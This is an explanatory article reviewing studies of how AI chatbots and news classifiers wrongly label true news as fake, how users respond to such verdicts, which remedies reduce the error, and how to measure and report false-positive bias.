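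The optional condition shows who asks for a verdict but is less useful for measuring a verdict's effect. About half the participants opened ChatGPT's answers for most headlines, and the rest opened only a few. People who opened an answer were 29.4 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have opened the answers because they already found those headlines interesting or believable, so the difference doesn't show that the correct answers misled them.

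### Do newer chatbots have the same effect?

GPT-3.5, the model in that experiment, is long obsolete, and newer chatbots confirm far more true news. In two experiments with 705 Americans, He and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search. Participants in the first experiment rated their trust in eight headlines before and after discussing them with the chatbot. The chatbot's left-leaning and right-leaning versions both confirmed most of the true headlines.

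These more accurate verdicts mostly raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when participants saw the chatbot's politics as opposed to their own. Politics had a limited effect on true headlines that were far from a participant's own views. A correct "True" verdict raised trust in these headlines less if it came from a politically distant chatbot.

But people also followed the chatbot when it was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict. He and colleagues connect this to the tainted truth effect, an older finding about human fact-checks that a mistaken warning lowers trust in accurate content. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the number of harmful verdicts but doesn't make readers better at resisting the rest.

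Two features of the design make that last result less certain than the one from DeVerna and colleagues. Everyone discussed the headlines before rating them again, so there was no comparison group to show how much ratings change on a second look alone. The chatbot also probably made its mistakes on harder headlines, where people may have been easier to sway. Randomly assigning a correct or incorrect verdict to the same true headline would solve the second problem, but researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

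*@Grok Is This True?* also included an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written the verdict, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The same wrong verdict could therefore do more damage among people who trust the chatbot.

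### AI scores and readers' politics

Some systems show a probability and leave the verdict to the reader. Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, tried this with 76 participants at Luiss University in Rome. In each of three rounds, they judged seven true and three false news items. People had written the false items in the first round, and ChatGPT had written those in the second. In the third, each item came with Grok's estimate of the probability that it was true, though participants knew only that the estimate came from an AI system.

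Manghi reports each error as a share of all decisions. Dividing by the number of true or false items gives the rates:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, with AI estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.8% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| True items that people rejected | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| False items that people accepted | 29% | 26% | 25% |

The AI estimates didn't improve overall accuracy. People rejected more true items in the third round than in the second, but the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.055), and the difference from the first round could easily be due to chance. The items also changed from round to round, and everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so harder true items in the third round could explain the increase.

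The result on politics is stronger. Manghi scored how far each participant's views would push them towards the wrong answer, for example when a true story supported a policy they opposed. A one-point increase in this score, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised the chance of an error by 6.3 percentage points in the first round and 15.2 in the third. The larger effect remained when Manghi accounted for topic, political direction and the order of items within a round.

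The AI estimates didn't stop people from judging news by whether it suited their politics. Participants seemed to disregard estimates near the middle of the scale, whichever side a story favoured. That would limit both the harm when such estimates are closer to the wrong answer and the benefit when they are closer to the right one.

### After the chatbot is gone

Regular use of a chatbot might also affect how people judge news on their own. MIT Media Lab had 67 people attend three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without help.

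*Your brain on AI* (Conner-Simons) reports that a chatbot initially made participants 21% more accurate. But by the fourth week, they were 15% worse at identifying fake news without it than they had been at the start. About a quarter felt they had improved.

The lab interprets the drop in scores as a sign of dependence on AI. That is plausible, but all 67 participants used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also have lowered their scores. A group that practised without a chatbot would help separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether participants accepted more fakes, rejected more real news or both. They should have rejected more real news if they were copying a chatbot's suspicion, and accepted more fakes if they had simply stopped looking for signs of fakery.

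### When readers already doubt true news

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis that Wack and Warren cite, suggests that many readers doubt true news. If so, it matters more when a model wrongly labels true news as fake. Some of this doubt may come from the experiments themselves, since people who are asked to spot fake news will expect to find some. But the requests to Grok suggest that people also doubt true news outside experiments, because about half of the posts that users questioned appear to have been accurate.

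A false positive can have a larger effect on a reader who already has doubts. Suppose a chatbot catches 80% of fake stories and wrongly rejects 20% of real ones. It is then four times as likely to call a story fake if the story really is fake. A reader who knows those rates should divide the odds that the story is true by four:

| Reader's belief that a story is true | Belief after the chatbot calls it fake |
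|---|---|
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% |

The first reader should still think the story is probably true, but the third should now reject it. If the story is real, the wrong verdict has turned the third reader's mild belief into disbelief. Real readers don't calculate odds like this, and the experiments haven't measured whether doubtful readers are easier to mislead.

The effect also depends on who reads the verdict. Someone who asks Grok about an accurate post may already disbelieve it, and then a wrong "false" leaves them as mistaken as before. A wrong "true" may do more harm, by convincing someone who rightly doubted a false post. Other people who read Grok's public reply may not have doubted the accurate post, so a wrong "false" could give them a reason to disbelieve it. According to Wack and Warren, another study of Grok found that its answers often reach only small audiences,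 which limits this harm unless somebody shares them more widely.

Wack and Warren describe experiments by Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. A chatbot that often labels real news as fake could further reduce trust in factual information.

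Confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. Human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, and Wack and Warren cite further evidence of this effect. Yet fact-checkers publish few confirmations, and Community Notes displays none. A chatbot may therefore be the only source of a direct "true" for many accurate posts that people doubt. If it wrongly answers "false", readers also lose a confirmation that they are unlikely to get elsewhere.

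## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

A lower false-positive rate is an improvement only if the model still catches about as many fakes, because a model that called every story real would have no false positives but would miss every fake. By that standard, giving a model relevant evidence works best, although the largest gains come from a database that already contained the answers. A briefing on persuasion tactics also helped two models in one experiment. An "unsure" option and a higher threshold for calling a story fake mostly reduce one kind of failure by increasing another. Further training can fail when the news changes.

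### Briefing the model on persuasion tactics

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy to try, but short instructions have mostly not helped. Lai told models not to treat a topic as unverifiable "simply because it concerns personal or celebrity matters", but this had no clear benefit. Giving models an expert role looked promising for only one of them.

A longer briefing did better in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, by Tong Guo and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, about three-quarters of which were false. They sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. The briefing listed the groups, how common each was and which tended to appear together.

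The test used GPT-4o-mini, with 240 false and 40 true claims about events after the model's October 2023 cutoff, such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse. The model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 as 50 simulated US adults, with profiles taken from real people's survey answers. Discernment was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

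Some versions of the briefing included a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, because accurate reports also cite experts and describe emotional events. Another version asked only whether the claim was accurate.

| Briefing for GPT-4o-mini | Discernment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| Question about accuracy | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.686 |
| Tactics only | 1.61 | 0.818 |
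| Tactics and reminder | 2.06 | 0.812 |

With the full briefing, average belief in true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, while belief in false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The model therefore didn't just become more lenient or more suspicious. (These are ratings, not verdicts, so they don't give a false-positive rate.)

The list of tactics and the reminder seem to have had different effects. The list improved the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random true claim above a random false one. Adding the reminder widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims but left the AUC about the same. On the 108 false claims for which GPT-4o-mini reported no factual basis, the reminder raised belief slightly, from 2.90 to 3.03, while belief in true claims rose from 4.20 to 4.69. For this model, the reminder mostly raised the ratings, which is much like setting a higher threshold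 for calling something fake.

The reminder mattered far more for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results cover the 40 true claims and the 105 false ones for which Gemini reported no factual basis:

| Briefing for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.680 |
| Question about accuracy | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 0.701 |
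| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 | 0.742 |
| Tactics only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 0.602 |
| Tactics and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 0.812 |

The tactics alone halved Gemini's discernment because its belief in true claims fell while its belief in false ones stayed the same. Gemini apparently treated persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood, so an instruction meant to help could make a model label more real news as fake. With the reminder added, Gemini became much better at telling true claims from false ones.

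The false claims may have made the task too easy. GPT-4o wrote all 240 of them, and for 192, its prompt included persuasion tactics from the same research. The true claims were mostly plain statements of fact, such as the length of the Olympic boat parade. A model told to look for persuasion tactics could therefore tell many of the true and false claims apart by style. Emotional or alarming real news would be a harder test, and it is the real news that such a briefing is most likely to make a model label as fake.

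The briefing helped people much less. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 US adults to the same five conditions, and each person rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing raised average discernment by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). The gain on unfamiliar claims was 0.42 points (95% range 0.03 to 0.80). Average belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing didn't make people more cynical about accurate news. However, 15% of the people assigned to read about the tactics dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

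### Giving the model evidence

When a model lacks information about an event, evidence helps more than advice. The 2025 study by DeVerna and colleagues compared reasoning before answering, searching the web and consulting a curated database as ways to improve 15 models' verdicts on 6,137 PolitiFact claims.

They scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six ratings. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model identifies. The two combine as

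F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Reasoning helped little. The reasoning models that did better than comparable standard models scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one of Google's scored lower. Web search and the database had much larger effects:

| Model | No documents | Web search | Database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
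| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gain from search as moderate because it varied so much between providers. The database more than tripled macro F1 on average, raising it by 233%.

That figure is weak evidence of how models would handle new stories, because the database contained the verdicts on the tested claims. It held summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each ending with PolitiFact's rating. For every claim, the system gave the model the three, six or nine most similar summaries. With six, the summary of the article about that very claim was included 98% of the time, so the model mainly had to recognise it and copy its rating.

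This is still useful for old rumours that circulate again, and it supports the researchers' view that these models' main weakness was a lack of the right information. But the database can't contain a verdict on this morning's events, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

Checking whether the extra evidence reduced false positives requires results for each rating, which the paper's appendix gives only for the best and worst combinations. The best, GPT-4o with both search and the database, correctly rated 95% of the 639 "True" claims, so its false-positive rate on them was at most 5%. It also correctly rated 98% of the "False" claims, so the low false-positive rate didn't come from rating too many claims as true.

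The worst result came from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B without documents, which correctly rated almost none of the "True" claims. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "Mostly false" for roughly 70% of all claims and gave at least a quarter of the "Mostly true" claims one of the three false ratings. These two results show how wide the range is, but comparing different models can't isolate the effect of evidence. The full results are public, so anyone could calculate each model's false-positive rate with and without the database.

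The appendix also shows that models often gave a rating even when the database failed to supply the right article, although the instructions told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. They typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims. They abstained nearly twice as often on "Pants on Fire" claims, partly because the system found the matching article for those less often.

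Every model would be in this position with a new true story, because the closest summaries would be about other claims. In the test, 60% of the claims had one of the three false ratings, so a model that relied on the summaries might reject the new story because it resembled earlier false claims.

More recent results confirm that search helps, provided the model reads the pages it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claim checks by 27.0 percentage points for the small model qwen3-8b and by 42.1 points for gpt-oss-120b, excluding abstentions. But a search returns short snippets of pages, and a model may answer from those without opening a page. On sports questions, openly available models gave out-of-date answers in 53 of 262 cases (20.2%) when they relied on snippets alone, compared with 1 of 48 cases (2.1%) when they cited a page they had opened.

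The models chose when to open a page, so easier questions could account for some of that difference. An out-of-date answer can also lead a model to reject a true report of a recent change or accept a claim that is no longer true. Opening pages takes more time and computing power, so a provider that wants fast, cheap answers has a reason to avoid it.

### Allowing an "unsure" answer

Every verdict on a real item is a confirmation, an abstention or a false positive, so

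share confirmed + share left unsure + false-positive rate = 100%.

An "unsure" option can reduce the false-positive rate without the model labeling any more real news as true. In the 2024 headline test, the option removed GPT-3.5's false positives, but it also removed most of the model's correct verdicts on both true and false headlines.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on a larger scale in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*. They collected 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health, and had three models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" without searching.

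| Model | Questions answered | Right when it answered | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 42.7% | 78.9% | 33.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.1% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.3% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Qwen-Max looks best if uncertain answers don't count and worst if they count as failures. It answered 9.0% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 20.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but for each wrong answer it avoided, it also gave about two fewer right answers. That trade-off may work well for medical advice but poorly for someone who wants to know whether a headline is true.

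True claims can bear most of this cost. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), models judged 300 claims from evidence that annotators had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. The evidence supported 105 of the claims and refuted another 105. The rest had insufficient or conflicting evidence. Two versions of the same Chinese model, Qwen 3.5, performed as follows:

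| | Smaller version (9B) | Larger version (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims judged correctly | 72 of 105 | 44 of 105 |
| Refuted claims judged correctly | 74 of 105 | 73 of 105 |
| Answers of "not enough information" | 93 of 300 | 151 of 300 |
| Accuracy of definite verdicts | 75% | 81% |

The larger Qwen model abstained more than the smaller one and was more accurate when it gave a verdict. It gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts but also 35 fewer right ones, and most of the lost right verdicts were confirmations of true claims. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a similar imbalance, judging 44 supported claims and 76 refuted ones correctly. The published figures don't show how many supported claims each model called refuted, so the false-positive rates could be low. Even so, the larger Qwen model clearly confirmed only 42% of true claims, although the evidence was available.

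Abstention is more useful when models abstain because evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models, and two more elaborate systems built from them, with only the unrelated passages as evidence. The four gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. They were therefore quite good at withholding a verdict when they had no relevant evidence, but they also withheld many when the evidence was sufficient.

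Models may sometimes abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to logic and exam questions could make models abstain and could change their accuracy. The extra option itself seemed to cause this, whatever its meaning, because the effect also appeared when "Unknown" was replaced with a synonym or a random word. Nobody has shown that this happens with news, but if it does, some "unsure" answers concern stories the model could have judged correctly.

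The drawback of an "unsure" answer depends on who receives it. A platform can send the item to a human reviewer, but the larger Qwen model answers "unsure" so often that reviewers would have to check half of all claims. A chatbot user has no reviewer, and in the headline experiment "unsure" answers increased belief in false headlines.

### Adjusting the threshold

If a model gives each item a score, a platform can set its own threshold for flagging items as fake instead of accepting the model's verdict. It collects items of the kind it expects to encounter, has people label them real or fake, and runs the model on them. If it can tolerate a false-positive rate of 5%, it sets the threshold so that only 5% of the real items score above it, then counts how many of the fakes still score above it.

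Raising the threshold for labelling an article fake can only reduce the number of articles a model flags, including those that really are fake. This is still worthwhile if, in the platform's judgment, the harm avoided by flagging less real news outweighs the harm of missing more fakes.

The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If 10 of 200 real items score above the threshold, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%.

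A threshold can fail when the news changes. Verma (2026) found this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, using simple classifiers that sort articles by the words they contain. The training data came from a popular collection of 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. On familiar topics, a classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 for detecting fakes. When Verma trained it on one set of topics, mainly US politics, and tested it on others, such as world news, the score fell to 0.81.

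Most of the errors on the new topics were false positives. This follows from another way to write F1:

F1 = 2 × fakes caught / (2 × fakes caught + false positives + fakes missed).

A score of 0.81 means about 0.48 errors for every fake caught. Verma then removed some of the real articles from the test to match the original mix of real and fake, and kept the same threshold. The score rose to 0.94, or about 0.12 errors for every fake caught. Removing real articles can't change how many fakes a classifier catches or misses, so the whole difference of 0.36 must be real articles labelled fake, which made up at least three-quarters of the errors in the full test.

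A new threshold could reduce those errors, but the classifier had also become worse at ranking fakes above real articles, which changing the threshold can't fix. Its average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475.

Changing the model also makes an old threshold unreliable. Chuai and colleagues set theirs just below GPT-5.4 mini's average score for "Mostly False" claims. The full-sized GPT-5.4 gave the same claims a much lower average. A platform that upgraded and kept the old threshold would probably miss many of those claims. The platform would have to score its labelled items again after every upgrade.

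Many chatbots return only a verdict, but repeated answers can replace a score. A platform could flag a story only if the model labels it fake twice. In Lai's test, that rule would have cut DeepSeek-V3.2's false-positive rate on entertainment news from 17.5% to 10.9%. It would probably also have missed more fakes, but the published results don't show how many.

A majority vote is less one-sided than a rule that labels a claim fake only when every answer is "fake". Pavlíček and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model about each claim five times, changing the order of the evidence, and took the majority verdict. The number of correct verdicts rose from 72 to 74 for supported claims and from 74 to 83 for refuted claims. Overall accuracy rose by 3.3 points (a range of 0.3 to 6.7), but the vote used about five times as much computing.

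### Further training

Further training uses labelled examples to adjust a model's internal settings so that the correct label becomes more likely. Unlike a new threshold, this can make the model better at telling real news from fake. The older detectors that had been rejecting reworded real news improved in this way when such news was added to their training data.

The model may learn a pattern that happens to separate real from fake in the examples but not elsewhere. In the collection that Verma used, the name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.0, because the real and fake articles had no subject labels in common.

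Cleaning the data didn't solve this. When Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score fell by only 1.2 points. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left a score of 0.93. The classifier could still recognise one news agency's editorial style, and lacking that style doesn't make another publisher's story false.

DistilBERT, a small language model that is more capable than the simpler classifier, learned the shortcut more thoroughly. Its F1 score was 0.9993 on familiar topics, but its average precision fell by 12.9 points on new topics, compared with 5.2 for the simpler classifier. The usual check, on articles held back from training, didn't reveal the problem, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on them. Verma also tested three models from this collection on LIAR, a separate set of short PolitiFact claims. Their AUCs were between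 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing.

The trained detector performed almost as well on articles from a later period in the same collection, but the real articles still came from Reuters. This suggests that a trained detector may keep working over time but fail when the topic or publisher changes, as often happens with breaking news.

Further training might harm current chatbots less than it harms these classifiers, because chatbots are far larger and have broader knowledge. But developers would still need labelled real news from many publishers and on many topics, including surprising and emotional stories, and people to check the labels. They would also have to repeat the training and retest both error rates whenever a provider replaces the underlying model.

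## How should the bias be measured and reported?

A test for over-flagging needs plenty of real news, labels that people have checked, repeated runs, and error rates for both real and fake news. Many published tests lack at least one of these, which can hide over-flagging or make it appear where there is none.

### Include real news

If a test contains only false claims, a model that denies everything gets a perfect score. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on such a test, which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. The test used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?". In July, NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots with web access all 30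 questions.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Compared with ordinary search results, they left false information unchallenged less often, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. These results are useful evidence of how often chatbots accept propaganda, but not of how often they deny real events.

Adding true counterparts would have been fairly easy. One false narrative was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June. Asking why Ukraine bombed the monastery tests whether a chatbot accepts the false claim. The test could also ask whether Russia shelled it, to see whether the chatbot denies the true account. Leading questions about real events should encourage doubt, for example by asking why people are pretending that Russia shelled the monastery.

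Which real news stories to test depends on what the researcher wants to know. A random sample of published news is best for estimating how many real stories a platform would wrongly flag. A separate sample of surprising but true stories is a harder test, and closer to what people ask chatbots about. A single error rate for the two samples combined would not accurately describe either one.

### Separate old news from new

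A model may remember an old story instead of judging it, so researchers should report error rates separately for items from before and after its knowledge cutoff. They should also separate real items from fake ones, because a single accuracy figure would not show which kind the model gets wrong. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* cites a study by Fontana and colleagues in which performance fell after the cutoff only for real claims.

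A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to the model. In December 2025, fact-checkers looked at a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim was true, but the cancellation had happened in Scarborough in 2022, and all six models in the study could produce much of the relevant evidence from memory.

To find familiar claims, the researchers had each model write a fact-check without searching, then compared its evidence with the published fact-check. Of 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025, 17% to 29% were probably familiar, depending on the model. Familiar claims were easier even when the models could search the web. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro F1 of 61.2% on them and 49.9% on the rest.

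Removing familiar claims can leave too few true ones to measure how often a model labels true claims as false. Only 154 claims were new to all six models, and 19 of those were true. If a model labeled two of the 19 as false, its false-positive rate would be 10.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 31%.

Real and fake items should also come from the same period. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 datasets. In two of them, Twitter15 and Twitter16, a simple classifier using only each tweet's posting time reached an F1 score above 80%. A detector trained on such data could seem to recognise fakes when it had only learned to tell one period from another.

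### Check the labels

Some collections label every article by its publisher, which is easy but often wrong for individual stories. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was reliable, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the newspaper had a low rating. A model that called it fake would have been scored as correct, and the false positive would not have been counted.

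When articles are labelled according to their publisher, a detector can also score well by recognising the publisher. One trained detector was 96.9% accurate when the training and test articles came from the same outlets, but its accuracy averaged 80.4% when the test articles came from different outlets.

Labelling each article separately is better, but labels taken from a single rating site can still be wrong. GossipCop often didn't link to the story it was rating, so Shu and colleagues searched for it using GossipCop's headline with negative words such as "NOT" removed. This search could return the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues found an article labelled unreliable that collected celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York and included their tweets as evidence.

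Tests on the same collection could also miss over-flagging of celebrity news. When Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its headlines, the words most predictive of unreliable news were mostly celebrities' names, including "Brad" and "Pitt". A detector that flagged any story about Brad Pitt as fake might therefore score well on this collection.

Even a few wrong labels can greatly distort a low false-positive rate. If a share *m* of the items labelled real are actually fake, then

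measured false-positive rate = (1 − *m*) × true false-positive rate + *m* × recall on fake items.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that 6.7% of 1,749 fact-verification items had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Suppose 6.7% of the items labelled real in a test are fake. A model that flags 5% of real items and 80% of fakes would have a measured false-positive rate of 10%, twice the true rate.

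Other items have no answer that a model could reasonably be expected to find. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing who the senator is. Their annotators found that at least half the claims sampled from 29 collections couldn't be properly judged without a web search.

A valid answer can also count as an error. Given the claim "Vietnam is a place", GPT-4 answered that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and its verdict didn't match the label. Two annotators reviewed 100 cases from a set of PolitiFact claims where GPT-4 and the label disagreed. They agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30.

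Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random correct answers and 25 random errors. To measure over-flagging, researchers should check real items that the model accepted as well as those it flagged, and the people checking shouldn't know the model's verdicts. If they rechecked only the flagged items, corrections could lower the number of false positives but never raise it.

### Report both errors and the abstentions

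Two models that make opposite mistakes can have the same accuracy. The example below uses 500 real and 500 fake items, then applies the same error rates to a stream of 10,000 items, 5% of them fake.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real items called fake | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
| Fake items called real | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 for fake items | 0.82 | 0.78 |
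| Wrong flags in the stream | 2,850 | 950 |
| Correct flags in the stream | 450 | 350 |

Model A would wrongly flag three times as much real news as Model B, yet the two models have the same accuracy and macro F1, and Model A has the higher F1 for fake items. Only the two error rates show whether each model more often mislabels real news or fake news, and the expected number of flags shows the practical effect.

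Accuracy is even less informative when most test items are fake. Of the 154 claims in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* that were new to all six models, 105 were false. Answering "refuted" to every claim would have given 68% accuracy, while the models scored between 49% and 64%. The researchers avoided this problem by relying mainly on macro F1, on which that strategy would score only 27%.

Abstentions should be reported separately, because counting them as successes or failures can change the result. In 2024, NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false narratives and collected 570 responses. It reported that 389 (68%) contained no misinformation, a measure on which a chatbot that refused every question would score 100%. Of those 389 responses, 144 were refusals and 245 (43% of all responses) debunked the claim.

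NPR used a stricter standard, counting a response as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate answer or challenge, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. It labelled responses that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as failures. Google objected that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links. Reporting muddled answers separately would let readers decide how much they matter.

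The same rule can also apply to real news. If a chatbot spends five paragraphs doubting a true story and confirms it in the sixth, the answer is muddled. Calling it a false positive would exaggerate the error, but calling it a confirmation would ignore the doubts many readers will see first.

Researchers should also report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the AUC, if the model provides scores. If it gives only verdicts, they can report d-prime and the criterion instead.

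### Use enough real items of each kind

To find out whether a model distrusts one kind of news, researchers should compare false-positive rates among real items of each kind. They need a margin of error for each rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* items, the usual approximation is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Lai had 379 real hard-news articles. With that many, a rate of 10% has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way.

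Comparing two groups takes more items, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| False-positive rates to tell apart | Real items needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
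| 10% and 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |

The size of the smaller group limits how small a gap a test can detect. With 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles, the smallest gap Lai's test could reliably detect was about 5 percentage points, if the hard-news error rate was near 10%. Adding hard-news articles would have lowered that threshold far more than adding entertainment articles, which could have lowered it only to about 4 points, however many were added.

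Researchers should choose which groups to compare before seeing the results. If they make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real gaps exist, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

### Vary the wording and repeat the runs

A result from one prompt may depend on how the researcher phrased it. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measured what he calls inter-prompt reliability, the agreement between a model's answers to prompts that mean the same thing but use different words. He wrote 20 prompts for each task, half formal and half conversational, and gave them to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

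In one task, rating 1,200 PolitiFact claims on the site's six-level scale, the average result hardly changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 with every prompt, on a measure where 1 means the correct rating and 0 means the furthest possible from it. In a separate task, sorting questions by type, its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%.

Liu concludes that models are more stable on tasks that rely on factual knowledge, and describes their repeated mistakes as "stubborn consistency". But individual ratings were much less stable than the averages suggest. Any two prompts produced exactly the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the claims. Presumably some ratings rose while others fell, leaving the average almost unchanged. A researcher listing the real stories a model rejects could therefore get quite different lists from two equivalent prompts.

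Some of those changes may have happened by chance rather than because of the wording. Liu set the models' randomness to zero, but more than a third of DeepSeek's wrong flags in Lai's test disappeared on a second run at the same setting. Researchers should repeat each prompt unchanged to see how often verdicts vary by chance, then check whether a new wording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

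Half the prompts should list "fake" before "real", and some should use "false" and "true" instead, because both the order and the labels could affect the verdict. Researchers should choose all the wordings in advance and report the range of false-positive rates across them, not just the most favourable one.

Taking the majority verdict across several prompts can make the results more repeatable. In the question-sorting task, using ten prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement from 0.71 to about 0.95. But voting can't remove an error that the model makes with nearly every wording, as Liu points out, so a true story that the model always rejects will still be labelled fake.

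The test should also specify whether it scores a chatbot's first answer or a later one. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually answer better when users ask them to look at the evidence again. Scoring only the second answer could therefore hide false positives that many users would see in the first.

Publishing every question makes later tests harder to interpret. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for those queries, and Google said it had updated some responses. A better score on those questions wouldn't necessarily mean the systems had improved in general. Researchers can keep some questions private for later tests, and should record the date and model version for each test.

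### When a gap deserves the name "bias"

A gap in false-positive rates is good evidence of bias against one kind of news if it is too large to be due to chance, appears with several prompt wordings and is based on checked labels. It should also remain when the real items in both groups are similarly old, detailed and plausible. If matching the items removes the gap, one group was probably just harder to classify.

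People can disagree about what fair treatment requires. A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

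Both could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a simple equation. Applied to news, it starts from the number of wrong flags for each correct one. If *b* is the base rate and precision is the share of "fake" flags that are right, then

false-positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall on fake items.

If two kinds of news have different shares of fake stories, an imperfect detector with the same precision and recall for both must have different false-positive rates. Suppose 30% of entertainment stories and 10% of hard-news stories are fake. In each group, the detector catches 80% of the fakes, and 77% of the stories it flags are fake. It then wrongly flags about 10% of real entertainment stories and about 3% of real hard-news stories.

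| | Entertainment | Hard news |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| Recall on fake items | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 77% |
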